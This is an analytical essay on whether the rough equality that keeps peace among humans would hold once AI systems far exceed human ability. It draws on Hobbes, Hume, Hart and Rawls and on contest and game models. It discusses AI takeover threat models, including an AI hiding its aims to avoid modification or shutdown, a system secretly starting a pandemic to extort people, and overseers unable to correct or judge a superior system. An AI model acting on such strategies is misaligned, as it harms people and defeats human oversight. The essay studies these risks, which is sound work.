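# The narrow range of human ability and the possible gap between humans and AI

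## The argument from the narrow human range

People differ greatly in ability, but the most able do not rule the rest. As the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) put it in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, "The physicists are not running the world." Grandmasters, mathematicians and brilliant strategists pay taxes and obey traffic laws like everyone else.

Some people take comfort from this when they think about artificial intelligence (AI). If very clever people live under law beside everyone else, perhaps very clever machines would do the same. The argument from the narrow human range is a reply to that comfort. It can be put in three premises and a conclusion:

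1. People live in peace partly because no one person can dominate the others alone.
2. No one person can dominate the others because human abilities lie close together.
3. AI systems could lie far outside the range of human abilities.
4. So the pluralism of human societies, in which many parties pursue their own ends and none controls the rest, is weak evidence about societies that contain such systems.

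The conclusion removes one reason for thinking that no AI system will seize control of anything, but it does not predict that one will. Someone who accepts all four lines can still expect AI systems to be harmless for other reasons, for instance because their makers gave them decent aims. The argument includes the word "partly" because law, habit, affection and the fear of prison also keep the peace, though philosophers from Thomas Hobbes to H. L. A. Hart have tied law itself to the fact that people are roughly equal in strength.

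The fact that physicists do not run the world could be explained in two ways. On the narrow-range account, the reason is that their advantage over other people is small. Patel thinks that power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate, and only a little from reasoning ability. If he is right, the reason is that ability is a poor route to power, and it might be a poor route for a machine as well. Both explanations fit the observation equally well, so it is not evidence for one over the other.

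### Terms and scales

Capability here means how well an agent performs cognitive tasks such as planning, research, prediction and persuasion. Power means an agent's ability to bring about what it wants when others resist, and it depends on resources, allies and position as well as capability. Patel had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. When someone asked him whether Donald Trump was therefore the most intelligent person in the world, Patel saw that his definition made Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. Defining intelligence this way makes it true by stipulation that greater intelligence brings greater power, whereas separate terms for capability and power leave that question open.

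The human range is the difference in capability between a weak and an outstanding human performer on a named task, measured on a named scale. A capability gap is the difference in capability between two agents or groups that exist at the same time. Rough equality means that no individual is strong enough to subdue the others for long without help.

The premises above need a named scale because they describe abilities as "close together" and machines as "far outside" them, and an order alone cannot support either description. Suppose three athletes jump 8.0, 7.9 and 4.0 metres. Their placings form an ordinal scale, which gives only their order. The placings don't show that two of the jumpers were almost level and the other jumped half as far as the winner. Metres form a ratio scale, which has a true zero, so "half as far" is meaningful. IQ points have no true zero and record only where a person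 stands relative to other people, so someone who scores 140 is not twice as clever as someone who scores 70.

### From the village idiot to Einstein

The best-known statement of the narrow-range idea is a drawing that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI, described in his essay *My Childhood Role Model* (2008). He wrote that in everyday life people picture intelligence as a line with the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other, which he thought parochial. His own line starts with a mouse and a chimpanzee, puts the village idiot and Einstein side by side just after them, and then continues far to the right.

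Yudkowsky was arguing against the idea that mice, chimpanzees, village idiots, average people, professors and Einstein are spread evenly along the line. Carl Shulman, another writer on the future of AI, had noticed that some academics seemed to imagine it this way. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter came close to endorsing this idea at a conference in 2006, when he looked at Yudkowsky's diagram and objected that Einstein belonged far off to the right.

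Yudkowsky and Hofstadter can both be right, because they may have had different quantities in mind. Yudkowsky specified that the distance between Einstein and the village idiot is tiny "in the space of brain designs", since the two have the same brain parts and differ by what he called engine tweaks. Hofstadter may well have been thinking of what the two men could do, and in that case the distance depends on the task. Most people have produced no original theories of physics, which puts them level with the chimpanzee and far below Einstein. But at learning a native language, Einstein and the village idiot are nearly equal, and the chimpanzee is far behind both.

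Even as a claim about design, the drawing has two weaknesses. Chimpanzees also have the parts that Yudkowsky lists (a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum), so those parts cannot show that chimpanzees are set apart from humans. The line also has no unit of measurement. Nobody disputes the order of the points, but Yudkowsky chose the spacing between them without measuring it.

The claim that the scale extends far to the right of the best humans needs a separate defence. Yudkowsky filled that part of the scale with characters from science fiction, such as a "Jupiter Brain", a computer the size of a planet, and he admitted that generalising from fiction is a fallacy. His better argument is that the brain is badly suited to intellectual work, because evolution shaped people to hunt deer and argue over who gets the meat. People struggle to multiply two three-digit numbers without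 paper, and Yudkowsky compared Einstein's physics to building the fastest car ever made out of Jello. This gives some reason to expect room above the best humans. Pocket calculators show that there is such room in multiplication, but they aren't evidence about persuasion or politics.

### A city run by mice

In the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares argue from the gap. One page, *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, discusses the hopeful suggestion that several coexisting AI systems would need property rules, and that those rules might also protect people.

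Yudkowsky and Soares ask the reader to imagine a city whose founders have handed the big decisions to real mice, which vote by running across a board marked with options. By law, the mice own most of the property, and the human residents must use it for the mice's benefit. The two predict that the humans will end up with almost all the real power. They claim only that the arrangement is unstable, and they add that such a prediction is not certain. They do not claim to know when the revolution will come or what form the next government will take.

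The example of the mice shows that legal title does little for an owner who cannot enforce it. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI systems would not enforce it on people's behalf just to avoid looking like thieves to one another. Nobody who sees a farmer take eggs from his hens concludes that he will rob his neighbours. In the same way, two AI systems could respect each other's property without agreeing that most of the Earth belongs to humans. They might also have ways of building trust that people lack, such as inspecting each other's minds for honesty or jointly overseeing the construction of a new system that both trusted to represent them. Humans could not join such a deal, because they could not tell an honest design from a deceptive one.

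An obvious objection to the story of the mice is that people can understand an offer and mice cannot. Yudkowsky and Soares would consider this difference minor, because their case rests on leverage and not on language, but it does mean that the story exaggerates the weakness of the human position. They also point out that until fairly recently people did not respect the property even of humans from other cultures. That supports the idea that property rules can stop at the edge of a group, but it also shows one people dispossessing another when both had the same kind of brain. Great differences in power can evidently arise between groups with no comparable difference in brain design, and rough equality between individuals did not protect the victims.

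### Trade and law

Matthew Barnett, who works at Mechanize, a start-up that builds training environments for AI systems, expects that unaligned AI systems, whose goals humans do not share, will mostly do better by trade and law than by force. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, a collection of brief posts, he predicts that they will campaign for legal rights, get jobs and exchange their labour for property. The world is not zero-sum, so people may gain from having them around. He does not deny that AI systems will become smarter than humans.

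His longer post *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024) bases a proposal on the forecast. An AI system with no legal standing has no legal protection against being modified or switched off, which gives it a reason to hide its aims. In the discussion below the post, Barnett gives the example of a system whose only goal is to make paperclips. Theft and fraud would be bad plans for such a system if it had roughly human capability, because it could be caught and deactivated, and would then make no more paperclips. With the right to own property, it could buy or manufacture them instead.

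In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein use game theory to reach a similar position. They propose that AI systems should be able to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages. Humans and AI systems could then make many small exchanges, and the value of future exchanges would make peace the better strategy for both sides. Salib and Goldstein stress that catastrophic conflict could still arise in many ways.

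This contradicts the narrow-range argument less than one might think. The paperclip example assumes roughly human capability, and Barnett's post assumes that the first unaligned agents will arrive before any AI system overwhelmingly surpasses people. A defender of the narrow-range argument can accept nearly all of this, since near equals are the agents who should find fighting unattractive. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith observes that classic analyses of AI risk rely heavily on the assumption that the systems could take over the world very easily and by many routes. Relaxing that assumption makes an AI system's choice about whether to try much more complicated.

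Near equality does not guarantee peace either. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, a paper partly inspired by an exchange between Barnett and another writer, considers AI with broadly human capabilities and still finds bargaining likely to break down, because the two sides would struggle to measure each other's strength and make binding promises. In a comment on Barnett's post, one critic imagines an AI system that could secretly start a pandemic and gain from it, since AI systems do not fall ill. Negotiating openly over this would be extortion, so the peaceful bargain that is supposed to be better than violence may never be available.

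The main dispute is over what happens after the gap has widened. Barnett's argument requires the institutions of the early period to outlast the conditions that produced them. This has some plausibility, since a pensioner keeps her savings even though she could not defend them against the rest of society. But the rest of society consists of millions of individuals, each about as weak as the pensioner and each with a reason to want savings protected. AI systems that could protect their own property by other means would not share that reason.

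### Five separate claims

Barnett and two colleagues later answered the book directly. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that it does not contain the evidence that its title would lead a reader to expect. The complaint has some force against the city of mice, which is an analogy. Evidence can get a better grip on the narrow-range argument once five claims that writers often run together come apart:

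- Human brains are alike in design.
- Human performance varies little.
- Capability much higher than the best human's is possible.
- Capability converts into power.
- A large capability gap will exist between agents alive at the same time.

The argument does not need the claim that human brains share a similar design. Two people can have the same brain design even if only one of them can do tensor calculus. The similarity still supports the argument indirectly. *Contra Alexander on the Bitter Lesson and IQ* notes that nearly all humans have approximately the same architecture, with vision, long-term memory and language, whereas an AI model may lack any of these or combine them differently. Human performance is therefore a sample from a single design, and its upper limit is weak evidence of what other designs could do.

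The argument also does not strictly need human performance to vary little. The psychologist David Wechsler calculated ratios between the best and worst performers on many human traits. Suppose the true ratio for strategy were a hundred to one. The best strategist would still need sleep, and ten ordinary people could still lock her in a room. The premise about closeness would need to be reworded to state that nobody dominates because human differences, wide or narrow, are too small for one person to overcome many. The argument would still hold if an AI system's advantage could be even larger. A narrow range alone is also not enough to prove the argument. People might be almost identical in ability while law alone kept the peace, in which case the same law might work for machines.

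The argument depends on the other three claims being at least plausible. If no machine could become much more capable than the best humans, human experience would be a good guide after all. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) complicates this comparison by denying that general intelligence can be reduced to a single linear quantity without arbitrary choices. It predicts that AI systems will be superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others. Yudkowsky and Soares grant much of this in *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, another page of their supplement. They accept that capabilities can hit bottlenecks and that greater intelligence may not always bring greater power. But they reply that animal intelligence is not a single number either, and humans still outclass chimpanzees. This is a fair answer to the objection that intelligence is not a single quantity,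 but it leaves open which tasks a machine must excel at before the comparison with chimpanzees applies.

Whether greater capability brings greater power is a separate question. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case* (2022), Katja Grace, a researcher on the future of AI, lays out the standard case for AI risk to look for its gaps. One step in that case is that AI systems would have more access to power and resources because they would be far more intelligent than humans. But if power levels off as capability rises (saturation), a system far above the human range might be only a little more powerful than a gifted person.

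A large gap between contemporaries is different from room for ability to rise far above today's human level. AI systems could one day exceed every person now living by an enormous margin without any of them being far ahead of its own rivals, if each advance spread quickly from its first developer to everyone else (diffusion). It is hard to count the rivals, because software can be copied. Yudkowsky and Soares treat any amount of cognitive machinery that does not seriously compete with itself as a single AI, so a thousand copies working towards one end would count as one agent, with an advantage in numbers that no individual human has ever had. Rivalry among AI systems protects people only if people are among the rivals. Two evenly matched systems might hold each other in check and still divide human property between them, so the gap that matters most for the argument is the one between AI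 systems and people, with any AI systems that people can command counted on the people's side.

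## Political philosophy on peace among unequals

The idea that peace depends on rough equality long predates computers. In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes accepted that one man may be plainly stronger or quicker-witted than another, but he thought this mattered less than it seems to because the weakest man can still kill the strongest, "either by secret machination or by confederacy with others". A cook can poison a champion wrestler, and twenty neighbours can overpower him. On this account, peace requires people to be vulnerable to one another, but it does not require them to be equally talented.

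Hobbes also argued, less convincingly, that people have equal minds. He thought prudence was only experience, which people gain equally when they spend equal time and attention on the same things. As further proof, he observed that nearly everyone is content with his own share of wisdom, and he thought such contentment was usually the best sign that something is equally distributed. He left out science, by which he meant skill in reasoning from general rules, because very few people have it. This is a large exception for machines, since AI systems might be strongest in this kind of reasoning. A thousand AI copies that pooled what they learned could also gather far more experience in a year than any person.

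The argument about bodies also needs adjusting for AI. An AI system has no living body to kill, and destroying one copy may leave the others running. But it still depends on electricity, chips and buildings, and at present on the people who look after them, so people acting by stealth or in alliance still have targets. Hobbes gave no fixed number of allies that makes people safe, because the number depends on the enemy's strength.

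### Why the strong keep their promises

Hobbes argues that rough equality by itself leads to war. People of similar ability have similar hopes of getting what they want, so two people who want the same thing and cannot share it become enemies, and each has a reason to attack first. Peace requires a sovereign strong enough to punish everyone. But rough equality also gives even the strongest a reason to want such a sovereign, since nobody can win the war alone.

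Hobbes's sovereign is far stronger than any subject, but only because soldiers, clerks and taxpayers obey him. In *Of the Kingdom of God by Nature*, chapter 31 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes called rebellion the natural punishment for negligent government. An AI system whose robots ran its power stations and fought its battles would not depend on its subjects in this way, so peace under a sovereign does not show that people could live peacefully under such a system.

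Hobbes came closest to the problem of a very strong agent in *Of Other Laws of Nature*, chapter 15, where he answers a character called the Fool, who asks why anyone should keep an agreement when breaking it would benefit him, especially if the gain would let him ignore other people's power. Hobbes replies that in a state of war nobody can hope to defend himself "by his own strength, or wit" without confederates. Someone who declares it reasonable to cheat his allies can keep them only through their mistakes, and a sensible person does not rely on such mistakes for his survival.

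This is a fair reply to most human cheats, though weaker against one who keeps his opinions to himself. But an agent that needs no allies gets no reason from it to be honest. Hobbes himself wrote in chapter 31 that a man of "power irresistible" would have had no reason not to rule everyone at his own discretion, without any agreement. He applied the point to God, but it leaves the subjects of any other irresistible agent with no protection beyond that agent's goodwill.

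### Creatures that cannot resist

David Hume reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. In *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he argued that people have rules of property because the rules are useful, and that they are useful only in certain conditions. He varied the conditions one at a time. If nature supplied unlimited amounts of everything, nobody would bother to call anything "mine". If people cared for strangers as they do for themselves, they would need no boundary stones. In a famine or after a shipwreck, the rules give way to self-preservation.

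Hume then imagined a species that lives among humans and can reason, but is so weak in body and mind that it could never resist us or make us feel its resentment. He thought that we would owe such creatures gentle treatment but not justice. They could own nothing against our will, and only our compassion would protect them. Our dealings with them would not count as society, which "supposes a degree of equality". The city of mice is nearly the same case, but with legal title added.

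Hume's passage describes life beside far more capable machines if people take the place of the weak species. But he also wrote that the superiority of Europeans over American Indians "tempted us to imagine ourselves on the same footing", and so to throw off justice and even humanity. Europeans dropped these restraints even though the Indians could reason and fight back. A stronger party that wrongly believes the weaker one is helpless can evidently do great harm before it learns otherwise.

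Hume's other example is more hopeful. He thought that men, if united, were strong enough to keep women in slavery everywhere, but that women could commonly break up the men's alliance and win a share of society's rights. A weaker party can therefore be fairly safe without matching the stronger side's force, if it can divide that side. People facing several AI systems would need to win some of them over. Hume credited the women's success to charm and social skill, and it is hard to say what would win over an AI system.

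### Laws among unequal states

Two twentieth-century philosophers turned these ideas into general conditions for law and justice. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), H. L. A. Hart listed plain facts about people that give any society a reason to have rules against violence, theft and fraud. One is that people are vulnerable. If they had shells that no neighbour could pierce, the rule against killing would lose its most obvious point. Another is that people are approximately equal. They differ in strength and even more in intellect, but nobody can subdue the rest for long without help, because even the strongest must sleep. Mutual restraint therefore suits nearly everyone, and the law-abiding majority can punish the few who cheat.

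Hart contrasted relations between individuals with relations between states. States differ so much in strength that no standing arrangement can reliably punish the strongest, and he thought this helped to explain why international law has not become an organised system of force like the law inside a country. The comparison suggests that great inequality can lead to something milder than the absolute command Hume described. Very unequal states trade with one another, sign treaties and mostly keep them. Hobbes described kings as gladiators with their weapons pointed at each other, yet he thought their subjects escaped the misery of individuals without a government. But a powerful state can break a rule that becomes inconvenient, and its weaker neighbours may have to accept this.

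Even a small state can usually do some harm to a large one, for example by closing a port or acquiring a nuclear weapon. The history of unequal states is therefore better evidence about AI systems that people can still harm than about systems they cannot.

John Rawls, in section 22 of *A Theory of Justice* (1971), drew on Hume to describe the "circumstances of justice", the conditions in which cooperation is both possible and necessary. People in these circumstances have roughly similar powers of body and mind, or at any rate no one can dominate the rest. They are vulnerable to attack, and others acting together can block any one person's plans. Because the weaker condition, that no one can dominate, is enough, an AI system that surpassed everyone at mathematics would break the similarity of powers without ending the circumstances of justice. They would end if a system could defeat the united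 efforts of everyone else.

### Equality as a concession

In *Dangerous Science* (2020), written for a conference in Cologne on dangerous research, Mathias Risse asks whether population genetics or AI might undermine philosophical ideas about equality. He describes a different reading of Hobbes, in which Hobbes thought people should acknowledge each other as equals for the sake of peace, although he did not believe they are in fact equal. His reason was that open dispute about who is superior never ends.

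In chapter 15 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes argued that if nature made people equal, they should acknowledge it. If nature made them unequal, they should still admit equality, because people who think themselves equal will make peace only on equal terms. He called the refusal to do so pride. Chapter 13 presents equality as a fact, so Hobbes probably believed people were equal and added the argument about inequality for readers who doubted it.

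An agent far stronger than everyone else would remove the basis for peace if peace depends on people being roughly equal in strength. But if peace depends on people agreeing to treat one another as equals, a difference in ability is not an obstacle in itself. Courts already hold brilliant and dull people to the same laws, and a brilliant machine might accept the same treatment. People might also have reason to treat AI systems as equals if the systems would not keep the peace on other terms. Salib and Goldstein's proposal to give AI systems legal rights rests on similar reasoning.

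But the proud man makes this concession because those he slights will fight him, and he may lose. Against Aristotle, who thought the wise were naturally fit to command, Hobbes remarked that the self-declared wise hardly ever win when they fight people who distrust their own wisdom. If they always won, the other side's refusal to make peace would do them little harm. The second reading therefore works even when people differ greatly in talent, but it too gives an invulnerable agent no prudent reason to treat anyone as an equal. Such an agent might still do so out of conviction, but people's safety would then depend on its motives.

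### What the stronger party owes

Many readers will find Hume's conclusion repellent. A newborn baby cannot resist anyone, yet few people think its parents owe it only kindness rather than justice. The people Europeans dispossessed had a right to their land whether or not they could defend it. Rawls himself denied that "to each according to his threat advantage" was a conception of justice. If these objections to Hume are right, a superhuman AI system that took people's property would wrong them just as a human thief does.

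They may well be right about what a stronger agent ought to do, but the narrow-range argument is about what it will do. The Europeans had a duty to respect Indian property but did not. A duty helps to predict behaviour only when the agent cares about it or somebody can enforce it. Babies are mostly safe because their parents love them, and because neighbours and courts can step in if the parents do not. An AI system might care about justice too, but the size of the capability gap does not make that more likely.

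Good motives might not be enough. Robert Sparrow's *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023) starts from a 1970 remark by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that computers might keep us as pets if we were lucky. Sparrow draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit, for whom one agent dominates another if it has the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, that is, without having to take account of the other's interests. An agent can have this capacity and never use it, so a kind owner who gives a pet the run of the house still dominates it.

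Sparrow argues that even if an AI system only ever acted in people's interests, they would still be subject to its whims, because it could harm them if it wanted to. They would be free only if it could not act against them, and he doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence. He concludes that concern for freedom is a strong reason to halt research that might produce one. Sparrow admits that a machine certain never to want to do harm pushes republican intuitions to their limits, and even some readers who share his idea of freedom may hesitate to apply it to that case.

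Sparrow's argument is about freedom, and people could live in peace for centuries while lacking freedom in his sense. But one of his remarks about government bears on the first premise. He says the ultimate check on a government's power is its citizens' capacity to overthrow it. Without that capacity, elections and consultations continue only as long as the ruler wants to hold them.

### When overseers cannot judge

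Societies have long experience of giving power to people who know more than their overseers. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Tony Rost (2026) asks how far that experience extends. He argues that theories of government assume that those who govern and those they govern have roughly comparable minds. To explore what happens when they don't, he imagines a superintelligent system with a limited public task, such as verifying treaties, under a constitution that lets people suspend or dissolve it. He assumes that the system at least tries to do its job.

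He applies six checks, first to human institutions and then to the imagined system:

| Check | A human example | With a radical capability gap |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy: can citizens follow and accept the reasons? | Judges in Wisconsin may consult a secret risk score, with warnings about its limits | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Accountability: can someone demand answers and impose penalties? | Central bankers publish minutes, testify and can lose their posts | Weakens, though technical progress might help |
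| Corrigibility: can people correct it or shut it down? | Roman dictators had a six-month limit | Unsolved, though technical progress might help |
| Non-domination: can people contest its decisions? | Member states, Parliament and courts can challenge the European Commission | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity: does it act only where lower levels cannot? | National parliaments can make the Commission review a draft law | Fails, though better institutions might help |
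| Resilience: can the wider system survive its failure? | Regulators added layers of oversight after the 2008 financial crisis | Fails, though several systems might check one another |

The human checks reinforce each other. A central bank can be secretive about its reasoning, but it still has to face a legislature that knows whether prices are rising. Rost argues that with the imagined system, legitimacy, accountability and non-domination would weaken together, because all three depend on overseers who can judge the system's work for themselves. A constitution that listed all three would then have fewer independent safeguards than it seemed to.

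This is Rost's own classification of an imagined case, and he accepts that it is open to debate. If people cannot follow the system's reasoning only because they lack the right tools, engineers may eventually supply them, and legitimacy would become a problem that technical progress can solve. He also considers a single system, and says that several with different objectives might do better on resilience and non-domination. Judging results is often easier than producing them. A passenger who cannot fly a plane knows whether it has landed, and the pilot cannot persuade him otherwise. Rost grants that people might judge the system by its record, but he expects a far more capable agent to be able to shape the measures they use.

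### The vulnerability test

These writers disagree about what justice is, but they give similar accounts of what protects the weaker party. Hobbes's poisoner can kill, Rost's legislators can dismiss a central banker, and the Fool's allies can expel him and manage without him. For any two unequal parties, then, it is useful to ask whether the weaker can still hurt the stronger, replace it or do without it.

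Hurting the stronger party includes withholding something it needs, so people who control a data centre's electricity supply can hurt the AI system inside it. Replacing a party requires a substitute and the means to switch to it even if the incumbent objects. Doing without a party means that life remains tolerable after the relationship ends. For example, a town can often replace its only surgeon even though it cannot do without surgery.

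The size of the capability gap does not settle these questions. A system that is far better than people at every science may still be easy to switch off, and mediocre software may be very hard to remove if it handles all of a country's payments. The answers can also change while capability stays the same. A firm that dismisses its last bookkeeper can no longer do without its accounting system, even if the software has not improved.

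A weaker party's power to hurt also restrains the stronger party only if the stronger knows about it and expects the weaker to use it. The Europeans in Hume's example misjudged this threat.

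## Models of how a capability gap becomes a power gap

The capability gap at which a weaker party can no longer restrain a stronger one depends on how ability affects the chance of winning. Simple arithmetic shows that the same gap can bring near-certain dominance or only a slight advantage.

### How decisive an advantage is

Economists who study conflict use contest success functions, which are formulas that turn the strengths of the contestants into their chances of winning. The best known comes from Gordon Tullock, who was studying rent-seeking, the spending of money and effort to win a privilege such as a monopoly licence. If one contestant has strength a and the other has strength b, the first wins with probability

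p = a^m / (a^m + b^m)

The exponent m determines how much an advantage in strength affects the outcome. At m = 0, each side has an even chance regardless of strength. At m = 1, each side's chance of winning is proportional to its strength. At high values of m, the stronger side nearly always wins, even if it is only slightly stronger. The table gives the stronger side's chance of winning.

| Value of m | Twice as strong | Ten times as strong | A hundred times as strong |
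|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.94 | over 0.9999 | over 0.9999 |

A twofold advantage at m = 4 gives a contestant a better chance of winning than a hundredfold advantage at m = 0.25. To win 99% of the time at m = 0.25, a contestant would have to be about 96 million times as strong as its opponent.

A single hand of poker has a low m because luck in the cards matters far more than skill, while a long chess match has a high m. An attempt to seize power that has to work the first time may be more like the hand of poker, but an agent that could fail repeatedly without punishment would be in a situation like the chess match.

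Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, pointed out that the same kind of formula can describe wars, elections, lawsuits and rivalry between siblings. In his version, a and b are the resources each side commits, such as soldiers or money, and he assumed that both sides use them equally well. Using a and b for ability instead means assuming that the two sides have equal resources and differ only in how well they use them. That assumption would not hold for a newly built AI system facing a government, because the AI would start with far fewer resources.

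Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya sort the theoretical derivations of contest functions into four types and find that all four can produce Tullock's formula. This makes the formula a reasonable default, but it does not determine the value of m for a struggle between people and machines.

Hirshleifer's main aim was to propose a rival formula, in which the chance of winning depends on the difference between the two strengths and not on their ratio:

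p = 1 / (1 + e^(k(b − a)))

Here k, like m in Tullock's formula, sets how strongly an advantage in strength affects the chance of winning. With k = 0.04, a side with strength 200 beats a side with strength 100 about 98% of the time, but a side with strength 2 beats a side with strength 1 only 51% of the time. Tullock's formula gives the same odds in both contests because it depends only on the ratio of strengths, so it needs a ratio scale. Hirshleifer's formula needs only a scale on which equal steps mean the same thing everywhere, but it is doubtful that any existing measure of general ability meets even that standard.

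Hirshleifer thought the ratio formula suited an open battlefield where both sides have full information and weapons that stay fully effective. He thought the difference formula suited conflicts with places to hide, poor information and a victor who gets tired or distracted. A side that commits nothing loses everything under the ratio formula but keeps something under the difference formula. In one of his examples, a prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. The side that values it more commits about 66 units of effort, and the other side gives up without a fight but still keeps 6.7% of the prize. The sides differ in how much they want the prize, not in ability, but the example shows that a side that surrenders need not lose everything if the victor finds it hard to hunt down all it has.

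### One against ten

Tullock's formula can be applied to an alliance by adding up its members' abilities. With m = 1, an agent of ability 2 facing ten allies of ability 1 each wins with probability 2/12, or 17%. An agent of ability 100 wins against the same ten with probability 100/110, or 91%. Hobbes's point that allies can overcome the strongest man holds in the first case and mostly fails in the second. The ten would need another ninety allies to reach even odds, whatever the value of m.

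The value of m affects how much the allies gain by uniting. At m = 4, the agent of ability 2 beats the united ten only 0.2% of the time. If the ten instead compete separately, each for themselves, the many-player version of the formula gives that agent a 62% chance of winning.

Whether abilities add up depends on the task. Ten people can dig a ditch about ten times as fast as one person. But ten mediocre chess players who confer over each move won't play ten times as well as one of them, and may play little better than the best of them. If strategy works like chess, the alliance's strength is close to 1, and the agent of ability 100 wins about 99% of the time at m = 1. Groups do even worse at keeping secrets, because the least discreet member can reveal them.

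Adding up members' abilities can also underrate a group. A locksmith and a getaway driver can together carry out a robbery that neither could manage alone. But the sum can be too high, because allies have to agree on a plan and trust each other to follow it, and a very able opponent might bribe or deceive some of them. The sum is a fair guide for tasks that need many people, though it probably overrates the group at tasks that need one very good idea.

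### A curve that levels off

The examples so far treat ability as if it were strength. Suppose instead that an agent's power depends on its capability c in this way:

power = c / (c + 1)

An ordinary agent, with capability 1, has power 0.5, and an agent with capability 100 has power 0.99, which is less than twice as much. Power never reaches 1, however large c becomes, so if the power of allies adds up, any two ordinary agents together are stronger than any single agent. Against ten ordinary agents, whose combined power is 5, the agent with capability 100 wins about 17% of the time at m = 1, the same chance that the agent with capability 2 had when power did not level off.

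Saturation differs from a low value of m because it sets a limit that no amount of ability can overcome. At m = 0.25, extra ability helps only a little, but enough of it still makes victory nearly certain.

The size of the power gap depends heavily on where the curve levels off. If power is c / (c + 1000), where c is capability, an agent with capability 1 has power of about 0.001 and an agent with capability 100 has about 0.09, which is 91 times as much. This curve also levels off, but only far above both agents. Showing that power must level off eventually therefore doesn't show that it does so near the human range. Only evidence about real tasks and careers can show where it levels off.

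### Strength in numbers

An agent can also gain strength by multiplying. In 1916 the English engineer Frederick Lanchester published equations for a battle in which every fighter can fire at every enemy. Suppose A fighters of quality q face B fighters of quality r. The first side loses fighters at the rate rB, and the second loses them at the rate qA, so qA² − rB² stays constant throughout the battle. If it is positive, the first side still has fighters when the second has none.

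In Lanchester's square law, the strength of a force is its quality times the square of its number. The number is squared because a larger force both fires more shots and spreads the enemy's fire over more targets. One fighter of quality 100 has strength 100 × 1² = 100. Ten ordinary fighters, each of quality 1, have strength 1 × 10² = 100, so the two sides are evenly matched. A thousand ordinary fighters would match one fighter of quality one million. If strengths simply added up, it would take a million ordinary fighters to do so.

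The square law does not account for luck. Hirshleifer treats Lanchester's equations as the limiting case of Tullock's formula in which m is infinite and the stronger force always wins. The law also assumes that all the fighters can fight at once. The fighter of quality 100 could expect to beat far more than ten opponents in a narrow pass where they could reach him only one at a time.

Unity also matters here. Two forces of a thousand equally good fighters are evenly matched if they meet all at once. If one arrives in ten separate groups of a hundred, the other defeats each group in turn and loses only about fifty fighters in total.

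Holden Karnofsky's essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* argues that AI systems might not need to be cleverer than people to defeat them, because a great many systems of roughly human ability could be enough. Lanchester's square law shows why numbers could matter this much, since under it a force ten times as large as an opponent of equal quality is a hundred times as strong.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein warn that AI systems could soon outnumber people by orders of magnitude if nobody restricts copying. Like Yudkowsky and Soares, they would count copies as a single agent if the copies share goals and coordinate. Humanity would then resemble the force that arrives in separate groups.

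For the narrow-range argument, this means a large gap between two groups does not require a large gap between their members. Machines no better than competent office workers could still form a group that no human group could match.

But copies need chips and electricity, which people own at the start. Lanchester's model assumes that the fighters are already armed, and a million programs in a data centre are not. Identical copies also share the same weaknesses, so a trick that works on one may work on them all. The square law also does not clearly apply outside gunfire. It would imply that a thousand lawyers argue a case a million times as well as one lawyer, when they do not argue it even a thousand times as well.

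### A game in which trade beats attack

Contest functions describe what happens in a fight, but a strong agent may do better by not fighting. Salib and Goldstein's proposal to give AI systems contract and property rights rests on a game with two players, "humans" and "AIs". Each player can attack, which means trying to disable the other permanently, or ignore the other and pursue its own goals. The payoffs when AI systems have no legal rights are as follows, with the humans' payoff first:

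| | AIs attack | AIs ignore |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| Humans ignore | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each.

Salib and Goldstein first consider giving AI systems only basic protections, for instance against deletion. Humans would still make the systems work for them, but would treat them well enough that rebelling would not be worthwhile. With the payoffs above, this works if humans hand over 1,500 of their 5,000. But if a lone attacker gets 3,999 instead of 5,000, no transfer works. The AI systems would need more than 1,000 to prefer obedience, which would leave humans with less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving the systems alone. Humans would also be tempted to take back such a large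 concession.

Contracts avoid this difficulty because both sides gain from them. In the extended game, each honoured exchange brings each player 3 units, and then they can trade again. An attack still brings up to 5,000 units, but it ends the trading. After 1,667 exchanges, each player has earned 5,001 units, more than an attack could bring.

Mutual attack is still possible, since a player who expects to be attacked gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading. Salib and Goldstein hope that granting AI systems rights before they are dangerous would show them that humans intend to trade.

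The total of 5,001 also gives the same weight to gains in the distant future as to gains today. If each exchange is worth 0.1% less to a player than the one before, even endless trade is worth only 3,000, and attack remains the better choice. The discount has to be below 0.06% per exchange for trade to win. Salib and Goldstein's claim that discounting future gains would in general just raise the number of exchanges required is therefore true only for very patient players. The payoff for victory is also a single sum, though a victor could go on earning from what it had captured, and trade would have to beat those earnings as well.

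### How large a gap the bargain survives

The game has no variable for the size of the capability gap. Salib and Goldstein restrict it to systems of "moderate power", whose capabilities fall within a wide range around human level. They accept that the game fails for a system that could defeat humanity with almost no loss or risk, or that has nothing to gain from trade.

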